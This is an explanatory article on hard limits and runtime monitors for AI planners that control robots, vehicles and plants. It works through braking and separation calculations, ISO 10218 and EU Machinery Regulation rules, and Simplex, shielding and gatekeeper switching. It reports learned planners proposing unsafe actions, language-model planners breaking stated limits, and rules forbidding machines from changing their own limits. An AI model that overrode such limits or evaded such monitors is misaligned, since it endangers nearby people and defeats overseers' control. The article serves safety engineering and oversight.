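# Hard limits and safety envelopes for AI planners that control physical machinery

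## What is a safety envelope, and why is it kept outside the planner?

A safety envelope is a set of limits on quantities such as a machine's speed, force, temperature and position, which a separate mechanism enforces whatever the machine's planner proposes. The planner is the component that decides what the machine should do next. For most of the history of automation, it was a person or a program that engineers wrote by hand. In a growing number of robots, vehicles, aircraft and process plants, it is a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training and which nobody can check line by line. Such a model can appear confident while proposing an action that would injure someone or wreck the machine. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) states that the likelihood a model assigns to an action does not certify that the action is safe.

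*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "hazard" to mean a condition that may cause harm, "risk" to mean the likelihood and severity of that harm, "constraint" to mean a requirement, and "violation" to mean a failure to meet it. A safety envelope is built from hard limits. A hard limit is a constraint enforced by a mechanism, so the planner cannot trade it off against completing the task.

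Safety envelopes do not depend on AI. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use it as their main example of runtime assurance, a mechanism that checks commands during operation and replaces or alters unsafe ones. Auto GCAS needs no model of the pilot because it works from the aircraft's predicted path and the terrain below.

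### One command, from sensor to wheel

For example, suppose a driverless cart is moving straight towards a line it must not cross. Its top speed is 2 m/s, and it can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² and brake at up to 2 m/s². It computes a new command every 0.2 s (its control cycle).

Each command starts with readings from sensors, such as a laser scanner and wheel counters. Software combines the readings into a state estimate, which for this cart is its distance to the line and its speed. The planner takes the estimate and the task and proposes a command such as "hold 2 m/s". A low-level controller converts the command into motor current, and the actuators (motor and brake) turn the current into force. The cart moves, the sensor readings change, and the loop repeats.

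Machines can have more than one learned model in this chain. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes robots in which one Google DeepMind model reasons about the steps of a task and a second converts camera images and language into motor control.

An engineer can put a limit in the planner itself, through training or a written instruction. The limit can also go upstream of a controller, in a device called a reference governor, which alters the target that the controller tries to reach. Downstream of the planner, a mechanism can inspect each command before it reaches the machine, and a physical stop can sit at the end of the chain. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines a barrier as independent of the planner if its action does not rely on the learned policy, as with a safety-rated stop, a mechanical interlock or a separately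 enforced speed restriction. It also proposes measuring the share of critical hazards that have at least one such barrier. A cart with an independent brake to stop it at the line, but only its planner to stop it tipping over in a curve, would score one half.

Hobbs and colleagues define the enforcer as a component that receives the machine's current state and the planner's desired command, then outputs the actual command. The actual command must keep the machine within its limits and should otherwise stay as close as possible to the desired one. Some enforcers do this by switching to a simple backup controller, and others by correcting the command.

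### Limits, penalties and instructions

There is a cheaper option than building an enforcer, which is to write the limit into the training objective. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error to collect reward, this means charging a penalty for each violation. The planner then learns to minimise

cost + w × violation

where the weight w sets how much a unit of violation counts. A hard limit asks for something else: the lowest cost among the actions that involve no violation at all. In well-behaved problems the two give the same answer once w exceeds the limit's shadow price, which is the cost that a small breach of the limit would save. Below that price, breaking the limit pays.

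Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, measured the difference in simulated buildings. The limit was a comfort band for room temperature and the costs were energy and carbon. They kept the controller and its model of the building fixed and changed only the treatment of the limit. Lower scores are better:

| Treatment of the comfort limit | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
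|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, w = 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, w = 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty, w = 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty, w = 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

Anyone tuning on the training scenarios would choose a penalty weight of 10,000, which does marginally better there than the hard limit. On the unseen buildings, the same weight does 3.9% worse than the hard limit, because the shadow price varies with the building and the climate. A weight far above every shadow price is safe, but it only reproduces the hard limit. A penalty is the better tool when comfort is worth less than it costs to provide. When Chen and colleagues re-scored the runs on that assumption, the penalty beat the hard limit by up to 28%. It is sensible to accept a slightly cold office for that gain, but much harder to defend breaking a limit that protects someone's hand.

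For some problems, no penalty weight produces the best solution within the limit. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints in deep learning, gives an example with a single variable. Every weight below 1 yields a solution that ignores the limit, and every weight above 1 yields one that stays needlessly far inside it and performs substantially worse. The best permitted solution lies between these two.

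A penalty for breaking limits also works only if training produces a controller that stays within them. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained controllers to fly a simulated drone round a figure-eight slightly larger than the permitted space, so that following the path exactly meant breaking a limit. Even with the most effective penalty, the drone broke limits in 67% of training steps. After training, the controllers broke limits whenever they flew without a safety filter, although larger penalties made violations less frequent. With the filter, which sits between planner and machine, passing safe commands and changing unsafe ones, there were no violations. *Learning When to Act* (2026) offers weaker support, because its result concerns the quality of control more than the number of violations. On a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor,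 a reward designed around stability produced policies that needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps without the enforcer.

A third route is to state the limits in plain words to a planner built on a language model. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 164 pairs of an image and a stated limit, such as the maximum weight the robot could lift, with requests such as pointing to the objects that met the limit. The models of September 2025 broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, April 2026) reports a substantial improvement in a later model, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) reports further gains, including a model that halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes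 the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5's version of that function as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Better instruction-following makes violations rarer, but nothing downstream of the model catches those that still occur.

### The constraint set and the safe set

The cart's distance d to the line must not fall below zero, and its speed v must not exceed 2 m/s. The constraint set contains every state in which the cart breaks neither limit at that moment.

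If the cart is 0.5 m from the line and moving towards it at 2 m/s, it is not yet breaking any limit. But with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s every second, it needs v²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 m to stop. No command can now keep it from crossing the line, because even with the brakes fully on from this instant, it crosses about 0.3 s later at 1.4 m/s and stops half a metre beyond.

The safe set leaves such states out. It contains only the states in the constraint set from which the machine can still avoid breaking a limit later. For the cart these are the states with

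d ≥ v²/4

that is, at least 1.0 m of room at 2 m/s and at least 0.25 m at 1 m/s. At 0.5 m from the line, the highest safe speed is about 1.4 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet. This is also why it is not enough to clamp each command to a permitted range: "hold 2 m/s" is a permitted speed all the way up to the line.

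The property that makes a set safe in this sense is forward invariance. A set is forward invariant if a machine that starts inside it stays inside it. For a state x that changes with time t, and a set S that lies within the constraint set:

x(t₀) ∈ S ⟹ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

The constraint set fails this test because the cart at 0.5 m and 2 m/s starts inside it and then leaves. The set d ≥ v²/4 passes if the brakes come on at its edge. Full braking then keeps the cart on that edge until it stops exactly at the line.

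That proviso matters because, as Hobbs and colleagues stress, invariance is a property of the machine together with its controller and has no meaning for the machine alone. If a wet floor cuts the braking to 1 m/s², the cart needs 2.0 m to stop from top speed, and many states that used to be safe no longer are. The control cycle also adds to the distance needed. At top speed the cart covers 0.4 m between commands, so an enforcer that waits until the distance is down to 1.0 m will usually act too late.

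Practical calculations therefore add a margin and the distance travelled during the delay to the braking distance. In Or's review, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s and braking of 1.6 m/s², needs 0.30 m for the delay, 0.45 m for braking and 0.20 m as a margin, or 0.95 m in all. If something blocks the sensors' view and only 0.8 m of clearance is reliable, the command should not go through, even if it looks like a reasonable way to reach the pallet. A machine's safety envelope consists of its hard limits and the margins that keep it inside the safe set.

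### Why the enforcer is separate

The case for using a separate enforcer, rather than having the planner do this arithmetic itself, is that the enforcer is easier to verify, meaning to show that it meets its stated requirements. The cart's enforcer only compares a distance with a speed to decide whether to brake. An engineer can prove that the inequality is right and then test the code around it. A proof for a learned planner would also have to cover how it weighs routes, loads, deadlines and other traffic. Trials are not always a practical substitute for proof. Commercial aviation requires stringent evidence of safety for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so trials alone can hardly provide that evidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that complete verification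 of realistic learned systems remains out of reach. A separate enforcer limits what the planner has the authority to do, though the planner remains as opaque as before.

Keeping the envelope outside the planner also helps when the planner changes, and developers retrain learned planners often. Hobbs and colleagues reason that if the safety argument rests on the enforcer alone, it gets no harder as the planner grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when the planner changes. Their clearest example is the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders submit programs over the web to control a swarm of small robots. Each experiment is in effect a new planner, and checking every program in advance would take far too long, so the laboratory treats them all as black boxes and filters their commands to prevent collisions. The Robotarium is also an easy case, because the arena is small, cameras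 track every robot, and the motion model is simple enough for the safe set to be worked out in advance.

The promise needs more care outside such a laboratory. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) regards it as the main attraction of the design, but finds that nobody had precisely stated the conditions under which it holds, and that a widely used way of certifying commands violates them. According to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a hazard with an independent barrier needs new validation mainly when the barrier, its sensor coverage, its timing or the operating conditions change, but a policy update is still among the events that could reopen the hazard. For example, suppose a new planner stacks heavier loads on the cart, so the brakes now manage only 1.5 m/s² and the cart needs 1.33 m to stop from top speed. The proof about d ≥ v²/4 still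 follows from its assumptions, but the 4 no longer matches the brakes. So a new planner doesn't require a new proof of the enforcer, but somebody still has to check that the proof's assumptions remain true.

Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should add to confidence in a system's safety, but it does not remove the need for some confidence in the planner. One reason is that an enforcer acts only on limits that someone has written down in terms of quantities the machine can measure. A cart that never crosses its line can still drop a crate on someone's foot. An enforcer also adds components that can fail and points of attack, among other drawbacks. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller would do the job, or where exhaustive verification of the planner is feasible.

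A machine with a good filter still performs poorly if its planner is poor. The planner may keep pushing against a limit and being stopped by the filter, which produces a jerky motion that engineers call chattering. Training the planner with the filter in place reduces chattering, but *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) describes a constant risk that the planner will become dependent on the filter. In drone experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, controllers trained with the filter and a small penalty for each correction scored 214 out of a possible 250 with the filter on and 31 with it off. A penalty ten times larger raised the score without the filter to 211, but those controllers still broke limits without it.

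## How is a limit turned into a number, and who may change it?

An engineer who sets a limit starts with the harm and works back to a number. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets out the early steps. The manufacturer determines how people will use the machine and how they might foreseeably misuse it, identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each injury is, and decides which risks need reducing. It first designs out the hazards it can, then adds protective measures, such as a speed limit, for those it cannot, and warns users about any remaining risk.

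### From a hazard to a speed cap

Suppose the cart's line marks the edge of a loading dock, and the harm is a loaded cart falling on someone below. The edge is then the physical threshold. If a shelf hides the edge until the cart is 0.5 m away, the cart has to stop within that 0.5 m, and every delay or error uses up some of it.

The cart reacts after 0.2 s, in which it covers 0.2v metres at speed v, and then needs v²/4 metres to brake. The highest safe speed uses up the whole distance:

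0.2v + v²/4 = 0.5

Multiplying by four gives v² + 0.8v − 2 = 0, and the positive solution is

v = (−0.8 + √8.64)/2 ≈ 1.07 m/s

At that speed the cart travels 0.21 m before the brakes come on and 0.29 m afterwards.

This leaves no room for error. If the laser scanner can misjudge the distance by 0.05 m and the engineer adds a margin of another 0.05 m, only 0.4 m remains. The braking figure has to be pessimistic too. The Machinery Regulation requires self-propelled machinery to stop safely under all the load, speed, ground and gradient conditions that its design allows for. A manufacturer that allows the cart on wet floors, where it brakes at only 1 m/s², has to use that figure in the calculation.

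| Assumptions | Distance for delay and braking | Speed cap |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, no delay | 0.5 m | 1.41 m/s |
| Dry floor, 0.2 s delay | 0.5 m | 1.07 m/s |
| Dry floor, 0.2 s delay, error and margin | 0.4 m | 0.93 m/s |
| Wet floor, 0.2 s delay, error and margin | 0.4 m | 0.72 m/s |

The manufacturer could rule out wet floors in the instructions and keep the cap at 0.93 m/s, but the limit would then depend on somebody keeping the floor dry.

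The calculation must also use the worst-case delay. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that two general standards for safety-related control systems, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508, call for worst-case software execution times and an allowance for hardware faults. If the cart's software usually responds in 0.05 s but occasionally takes 0.2 s, the engineer uses 0.2 s. Using the average would give a higher cap, and the cart would occasionally go over the edge.

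### Keeping a distance from people

A line stays where it is, but a person may walk towards the machine while it is still braking. Many industrial robots that work without a fence therefore use speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the robot as someone approaches. The gap it must preserve is the protective separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with people:

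S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for the UR5, a small robot arm. It assumes that a person's hand approaches at up to 0.8 m/s and that the robot moves towards the person at up to 0.3 m/s. The controller takes 0.08 s to react, and the arm takes another 0.15 s to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
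|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 0.184 m |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.3 × 0.08 | 0.024 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while it brakes | ½ × 0.3 × 0.15 | 0.023 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it | assumed | 0.080 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | assumed | 0.020 m |
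| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | assumed | 0.020 m |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | sum | about 0.35 m |

The factor of one half in S_s comes from assuming that the robot slows at a constant rate. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* makes the same assumption. That paper puts a typical robot position error at 0.1 mm, small enough to ignore, so the 20 mm in the table is generous.

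The person's own movement accounts for more than half of the total, so the result depends heavily on the assumed human speed. The UR5 experiment used 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.6 m/s, the worst-case walking speed in ISO 13855. Using 1.6 m/s for the UR5 increases the distance from 0.35 m to 0.53 m. Either speed can be right, but the lower one is valid only while nobody can walk up to the robot at full pace, and the risk assessment has to record that condition along with the speed.

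Engineers sometimes leave a term out when calculating a limit. The framework in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* omits the robot's stopping distance, on the grounds that its main aim is to slow the robot early enough that it never has to stop. That may be reasonable for a layer that smooths the robot's motion, but a hard limit has to include stopping distance because the limit matters most when slowing down early has failed.

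By the same arithmetic, the cart needs more distance to stop for an approaching person than for a fixed line. At 2 m/s, it takes 1.2 s and 1.4 m to stop, including the delay. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.92 m in that time, so the cart needs 3.32 m before any allowance for error.

A robot that did nothing until someone crossed this distance would stop abruptly and often. The cells that Bajrami and colleagues worked with use two boundaries. Beyond the outer one, at distance d₁, the robot runs at its nominal speed. Inside the inner one, at d₀, it stops and the control system monitors the stop. Between them the permitted speed falls in a straight line:

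v = v_nominal × (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀)

More elaborate curves exist, but Bajrami and colleagues found the straight line sufficient, and a safety assessor can understand it during acceptance testing.

### Limits on contact

When a robot works so close to people that contact can't be ruled out, engineers limit how hard it can hit or press, a method called power and force limiting. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes two kinds of limit. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on a tool or workpiece, which concentrate a modest force on a small area of skin. Force limits usually matter for broad surfaces, such as the robot's arm or a padded cover.

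The limits also depend on whether the body part the robot touches can move away. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table. In transient contact, it pushes a body part that is free to move, such as an upper arm.

Take a force limit of 100 N and soft tissue that pushes back with 50 N for every millimetre of compression. Both are round numbers for illustration, not values from a standard. In a push, the moving mass has a fixed amount of energy to give up. If the tissue absorbs all of it and the motor adds none, then

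½mv² = F²/(2k), so v = F/√(mk)

where m is the effective mass of the collision, F the peak force and k the stiffness of the tissue. With m = 2 kg, the highest permitted speed is 100/√(2 × 50,000), or about 0.32 m/s. Halving the mass raises it to about 0.45 m/s, so a light arm may move faster than a heavy one.

When a robot clamps a hand, the hand cannot move away and the motor may keep pushing. The engineer then has to limit how far the robot travels after first contact, and a force limit of 100 N allows only 2 mm. At 0.32 m/s, the robot covers that distance in about 0.006 s. If it takes 0.02 s to detect the contact, it has to move at less than 0.1 m/s, and even slower to allow for braking. It is often better to change the layout so that no gap can trap a hand.

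### Alarm and trip bands in a process plant

Engineers can derive a chemical reactor's temperature limits in much the same way. Plants typically nest several limits. Suppose a vessel's designers vouch for its strength only up to its design limit of 200 °C, and that in the worst case its contents heat up by 3 °C a minute.

The automatic trip, which shuts off the heat, has to act early enough that the temperature peaks below 200 °C. If the sensor and valve take a minute to respond, the vessel gains 3 °C in that time. Heat stored in the jacket adds another 5 °C. The thermometer may read 2 °C low, and the engineer wants a margin of 5 °C. The trip point is therefore 200 − 3 − 5 − 2 − 5 = 185 °C.

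An alarm below the trip gives an operator the chance to fix the problem without a shutdown. If the fix takes five minutes, the temperature can rise by 15 °C, so the alarm should be set at 170 °C or lower. The normal range should end lower still, so that ordinary fluctuations don't set off the alarm.

| Band | Temperature in the example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal range | 140–160 °C | The planner chooses the temperature |
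| Alarm | 170 °C | An operator investigates and corrects |
| Automatic trip | 185 °C | A separate system shuts off the heat |
| Design limit | 200 °C | None; the trip exists to prevent this |

A learned planner may raise output by running hotter within the normal range, but it should have no way to change the alarm or trip points. Both points also depend on the worst heating rate, so a new recipe that releases heat twice as fast makes the existing settings too high.

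### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, who build the robots into working cells. The 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), its main effect is to spell out requirements that the old edition only implied.

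Many of these requirements concern safety functions, such as a protective stop, whose failure could increase a risk. It is not enough to choose the right speed or distance if the circuit that enforces it is unreliable. Standards grade that reliability by performance level, from PL a (the lowest) to PL e, and each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. The 2011 edition demanded PL d for safety functions across the board. According to IBF Solutions, the new edition largely abandons the blanket rule and gives each function its own default:

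| Safety function | Purpose | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | End all hazardous functions | PL c |
| Protective stop | End the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keep speed at or below the application's setting, at most 250 mm/s | PL d |
| Enabling function | Trigger a protective stop | PL d |

A designer can accept the default level or justify a different one with a more thorough risk assessment, which requires more documentation. The emergency stop has the lowest level here, which is reasonable because it works only if a person reaches the button in time, and the Machinery Regulation treats it only as a backup to other safeguards.

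In the table of contents of Part 2, ISO (2025) marks the annex on safety function performance, which contains these defaults, as normative, so an integrator who claims to meet the standard has to follow it. IBF Solutions calls the same annex informative, meaning that it offers guidance. The formulas for separation distance are also in a normative annex, but the contact limits are in an informative one.

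Part 1 of the new edition also divides robots by strength into Class I and Class II, and introduces a test for the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert (ISO, 2025). According to IBF Solutions, Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and PL b is usually enough for them. Almost all industrial robots will fall into Class II.

Most of ISO/TS 15066 has moved into Part 2, and ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because a robot's safety around people depends on the whole application. An arm that may be harmless when it moves a large box of paper tissues is dangerous when it carries a small hot bolt. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) count 81 defined terms in Part 1, up from 38, including "software limit" and "monitored standstill". They also find that manufacturers are now expected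 under Part 1 to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Part 2 of the standard excludes robots that the public can approach, and it does not cover the movement hazards of a robot arm mounted on a driverless truck, so the cart would need other standards.

### What a margin costs

With only 0.5 m of view along a 30 m aisle, the cart takes 28 s at 1.07 m/s, compared with 15 s at its top speed. Setting aside 0.1 m of that view for error and margin lengthens the trip to 32 s. A scanner that detected the edge from 1.5 m away would recover nearly all of the lost time, even with the same allowance, so improving the sensor is often a better way to gain speed than reducing the margin.

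Robot cells have a second cost, because every needless stop interrupts the work. A large protective field permits a fast robot, but people who are merely walking past keep entering it. A small field causes fewer stops but forces the robot to run slower, unless it can brake harder. Bajrami and colleagues set out to find the best compromise for a particular cell. Their camera recorded where people went over several shifts, and their software replayed those paths against each permissible field and counted the stops. It then recommended the field with the lowest value of

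(cost of a stop × rate of stops) + (cost of slowness × fraction of speed lost)

In one of the two cells tested, the recommended safety distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. The smaller field still met the separation requirement, because the method matches each field to a speed at which the robot can stop in time. Average productivity across the two cells rose by 9%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only two cells, and confidentiality agreements kept most of the data private.

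Recalculating the distance while the robot moves may bring bigger savings. Bajrami and colleagues cite an earlier controller that cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed implementation of ISO/TS 15066, though under idealised perception. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) attribute many unnecessary halts to the assumption that a person keeps moving at constant speed. Their method uses data on the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap during a worst-case stop. Such methods make safety depend on more measurements being right, whereas a fixed worst-case speed requires no measurement of the person's speed.

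Bajrami and colleagues gave their system no authority over the robot. It makes a proposal, which a safety engineer reviews, adds to the risk assessment and puts through the usual acceptance procedure. A perception error can therefore make the advice worse but cannot shrink the field by itself. The companies would not have allowed the camera into a working cell on any other terms. Even so, they hesitated to change a safety concept that had already passed its tests, because any change means a new risk assessment. In a survey of German integrators that Bajrami and colleagues cite, only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a working cell with new data. Making limits hard to change protects people from careless loosening, but it also keeps margins in place that nobody has examined for years.

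### Who may move the number

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive and govern who may set and change safety limits for most machinery. Under Annex III, section 1.2.1, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change the settings or rules if doing so could lead to a hazardous situation, and this explicitly applies during the machine's learning phase too.

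Suppose the cart completes a month of trips without incident and its software selects 1.3 m/s as an acceptable speed near the dock. At that speed the cart needs 0.68 m to stop, but its sensors still reach only 0.5 m, so the rule forbids the change however good the cart's record. The rule does allow the cart to learn a shorter route, or to slow down near a busy doorway, provided no hazard results. A lower number is not always safer, because a vehicle that learns to drive slowly over a level crossing spends longer on the tracks, where a train could hit it.

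The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that are foreseeable, when the machine goes on the market, as part of the intended evolution of its behaviour. For machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and varying levels of autonomy, the control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The movement space can be defined geometrically, but defining the task could be awkward for a planner built on a general-purpose model, which may attempt almost anything a user can describe. The manufacturer has to state what the machine is for, and there must be some means of keeping the planner within that purpose.

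A person supervising autonomous mobile machinery from a distance may use the remote supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. They cannot use it to raise the cart's speed cap when a delivery is late. If an owner modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan, and this creates a new hazard or a greater risk that requires additional protection, the change is a "substantial modification" under the Regulation and the owner takes on the manufacturer's duties.

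Manufacturers can certify most machinery themselves, but the European Union requires an outside body to assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The same rule covers such systems when they are built into a machine. The manufacturer can have the body examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's full quality system, or verify each unit. Ordinary logic units that ensure safety functions are on a less strict list, which lets manufacturers self-certify if they follow the relevant harmonised standards.

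This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid using machine learning in the enforcer. On a plain reading, a cart with a learned planner and a conventional braking monitor avoids the mandatory outside assessment, while a cart whose learned model decides when to brake for people may need it. But the Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so people could dispute whether the term covers a model that engineers train once and then freeze.

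The machine must be able to log interventions and uploaded versions of its safety software, and to keep that log for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machinery must also be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year. Both records are solely for demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

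*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a case where that restriction matters. A forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that shows why. The Regulation would require some recording in machines with self-evolving safety software, but section 1.2.1 gives the driver no right to see what is recorded.

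### The 2026 amendment

A machine with an AI safety component was once subject to both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed this from 27 July 2026. The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the machinery amendment was introduced at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

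In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that a high-risk AI system meets Annex III. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that the legislators meant to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, though the result will depend on what the Commission writes. Ståhl and Romani object that workers face two years of legal uncertainty, because standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The gap is real but partial, since the rules on who sets limits, on learning and on movement space still take effect in January 2027. The duties that the AI Act would have added, such as risk management and human oversight, must wait.

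Ståhl and Romani also worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could let AI-supported braking escape the high-risk category. The amended AI Act does exclude systems that serve only purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience, where these are unrelated to safety. But the EU added that any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, which covers the forklift's brake as the law now stands. This rule may also cover a planner sold purely to save time. The planner's maker can argue that its failure endangers nobody if an independent envelope would catch its errors, but that argument is hard to make without one.

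## How does a monitor take control from a planner in time?

A stopping distance protects people only if something acts on it. One way to do that is to keep a second, simpler controller ready and switch to it while it can still stop the machine. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who also co-authored the 2026 paper. Sha called it the Simplex architecture.

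Simplex has three parts. The planner, which the Simplex literature calls the high-performance controller, does the useful work and does not have to be proven safe. The backup controller might only be able to stop the machine, but it is simple enough to verify. The monitor reads the machine's state in every control cycle and uses a switching rule to select which controller's command reaches the motors.

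*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running. A learned planner poses much the same problem as a new controller. The monitor needs only the set of states from which the backup controller can recover, and it has to switch to that controller before the machine leaves them. If it switches much earlier, the planner hardly ever controls the machine.

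### When the cart has to brake

The cart's backup controller applies the brakes fully. The monitor makes a decision every 0.2 s, so it has to allow for the worst thing the planner could do before the next one, which is to accelerate at the full 1 m/s². Starting from 1 m/s, the cart would cover

1 × 0.2 + ½ × 1 × 0.2² = 0.22 m

and reach 1.2 m/s. Braking from there takes 1.2²/4 = 0.36 m. The monitor must therefore switch once the line is within 0.58 m. For any speed v up to 1.8 m/s, the switching distance is

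0.2v + 0.02 + (v + 0.2)²/4

The monitor can leave the planner in control for one more cycle if the cart is far enough from the line that, whatever the planner does in that cycle, braking at the next decision would still stop the cart before the line.

Braking from 1 m/s takes only 0.25 m, so more than half of the 0.58 m is needed because the monitor cannot intervene for a single cycle. Shortening the cycle to 0.05 s would reduce the switching distance to 0.33 m. The calculation assumes that the brakes engage immediately. If they take 0.1 s, during which the cart keeps moving at 1.2 m/s, the switching distance rises from 0.58 m to 0.70 m.

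### Checking the command that the planner proposed

The worst-case rule ignores the planner's actual command. If the planner only wants to hold 1 m/s, the cart covers 0.20 m in the next cycle and needs 0.25 m to brake, so 0.45 m is enough. Model predictive shielding takes advantage of this by simulating the proposed behaviour. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, set out the algorithm, which runs at every update:

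1. Read the machine's current state.
2. Simulate the planner for one update interval, Δt, and then the backup controller for a fixed time.
3. Call the simulated path valid if it stays in the constraint set throughout and ends in a state where the backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For the cart, that means standing still short of the line.
4. If the path is valid, apply the planner's command. If not, apply the backup controller's.

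If the simulation is accurate, each passed check ensures that the backup controller will still work one interval later. So when a check fails, the backup controller takes over from a state that the previous check already covered.

The weakness of this method is that it tests the backup manoeuvre rather than the course the planner would follow. Suppose the cart has to cross a forklift lane 2 m wide, counting the cart's own length. It is 0.3 m from the lane and moving at 1 m/s, and the next forklift is 5 s away. Driving on for 0.2 s and then braking would leave the cart standing in the lane, where the forklift would hit it. That manoeuvre fails the check, so the cart stops at the edge, though it could have crossed well before the forklift arrived. If the cart is slow and traffic is regular, it might wait there indefinitely.

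An algorithm called gatekeeper removes much of this caution by also testing later switches. It simulates the planner for a time T followed by the backup controller, and looks for the longest valid T up to a horizon T_H:

T* = the largest T in {0, Δt, 2Δt, …, T_H} for which the path is valid

The planner keeps control if T* is greater than zero. With a horizon of 3 s, the cart could drive for 3 s and then brake on the far side. It would clear the lane after 2.3 s and travel 3.25 m in total. That path is valid, so the cart crosses. Gatekeeper can also store T* and count it down, so it doesn't have to repeat the full search in every cycle.

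Model predictive shielding is the special case of gatekeeper that tests only the switching time Δt. If the path with T = Δt is valid, gatekeeper's search will find it, so T* is at least Δt and the planner keeps control. Gatekeeper therefore accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts. It also accepts some states that model predictive shielding rejects, as the forklift lane shows.

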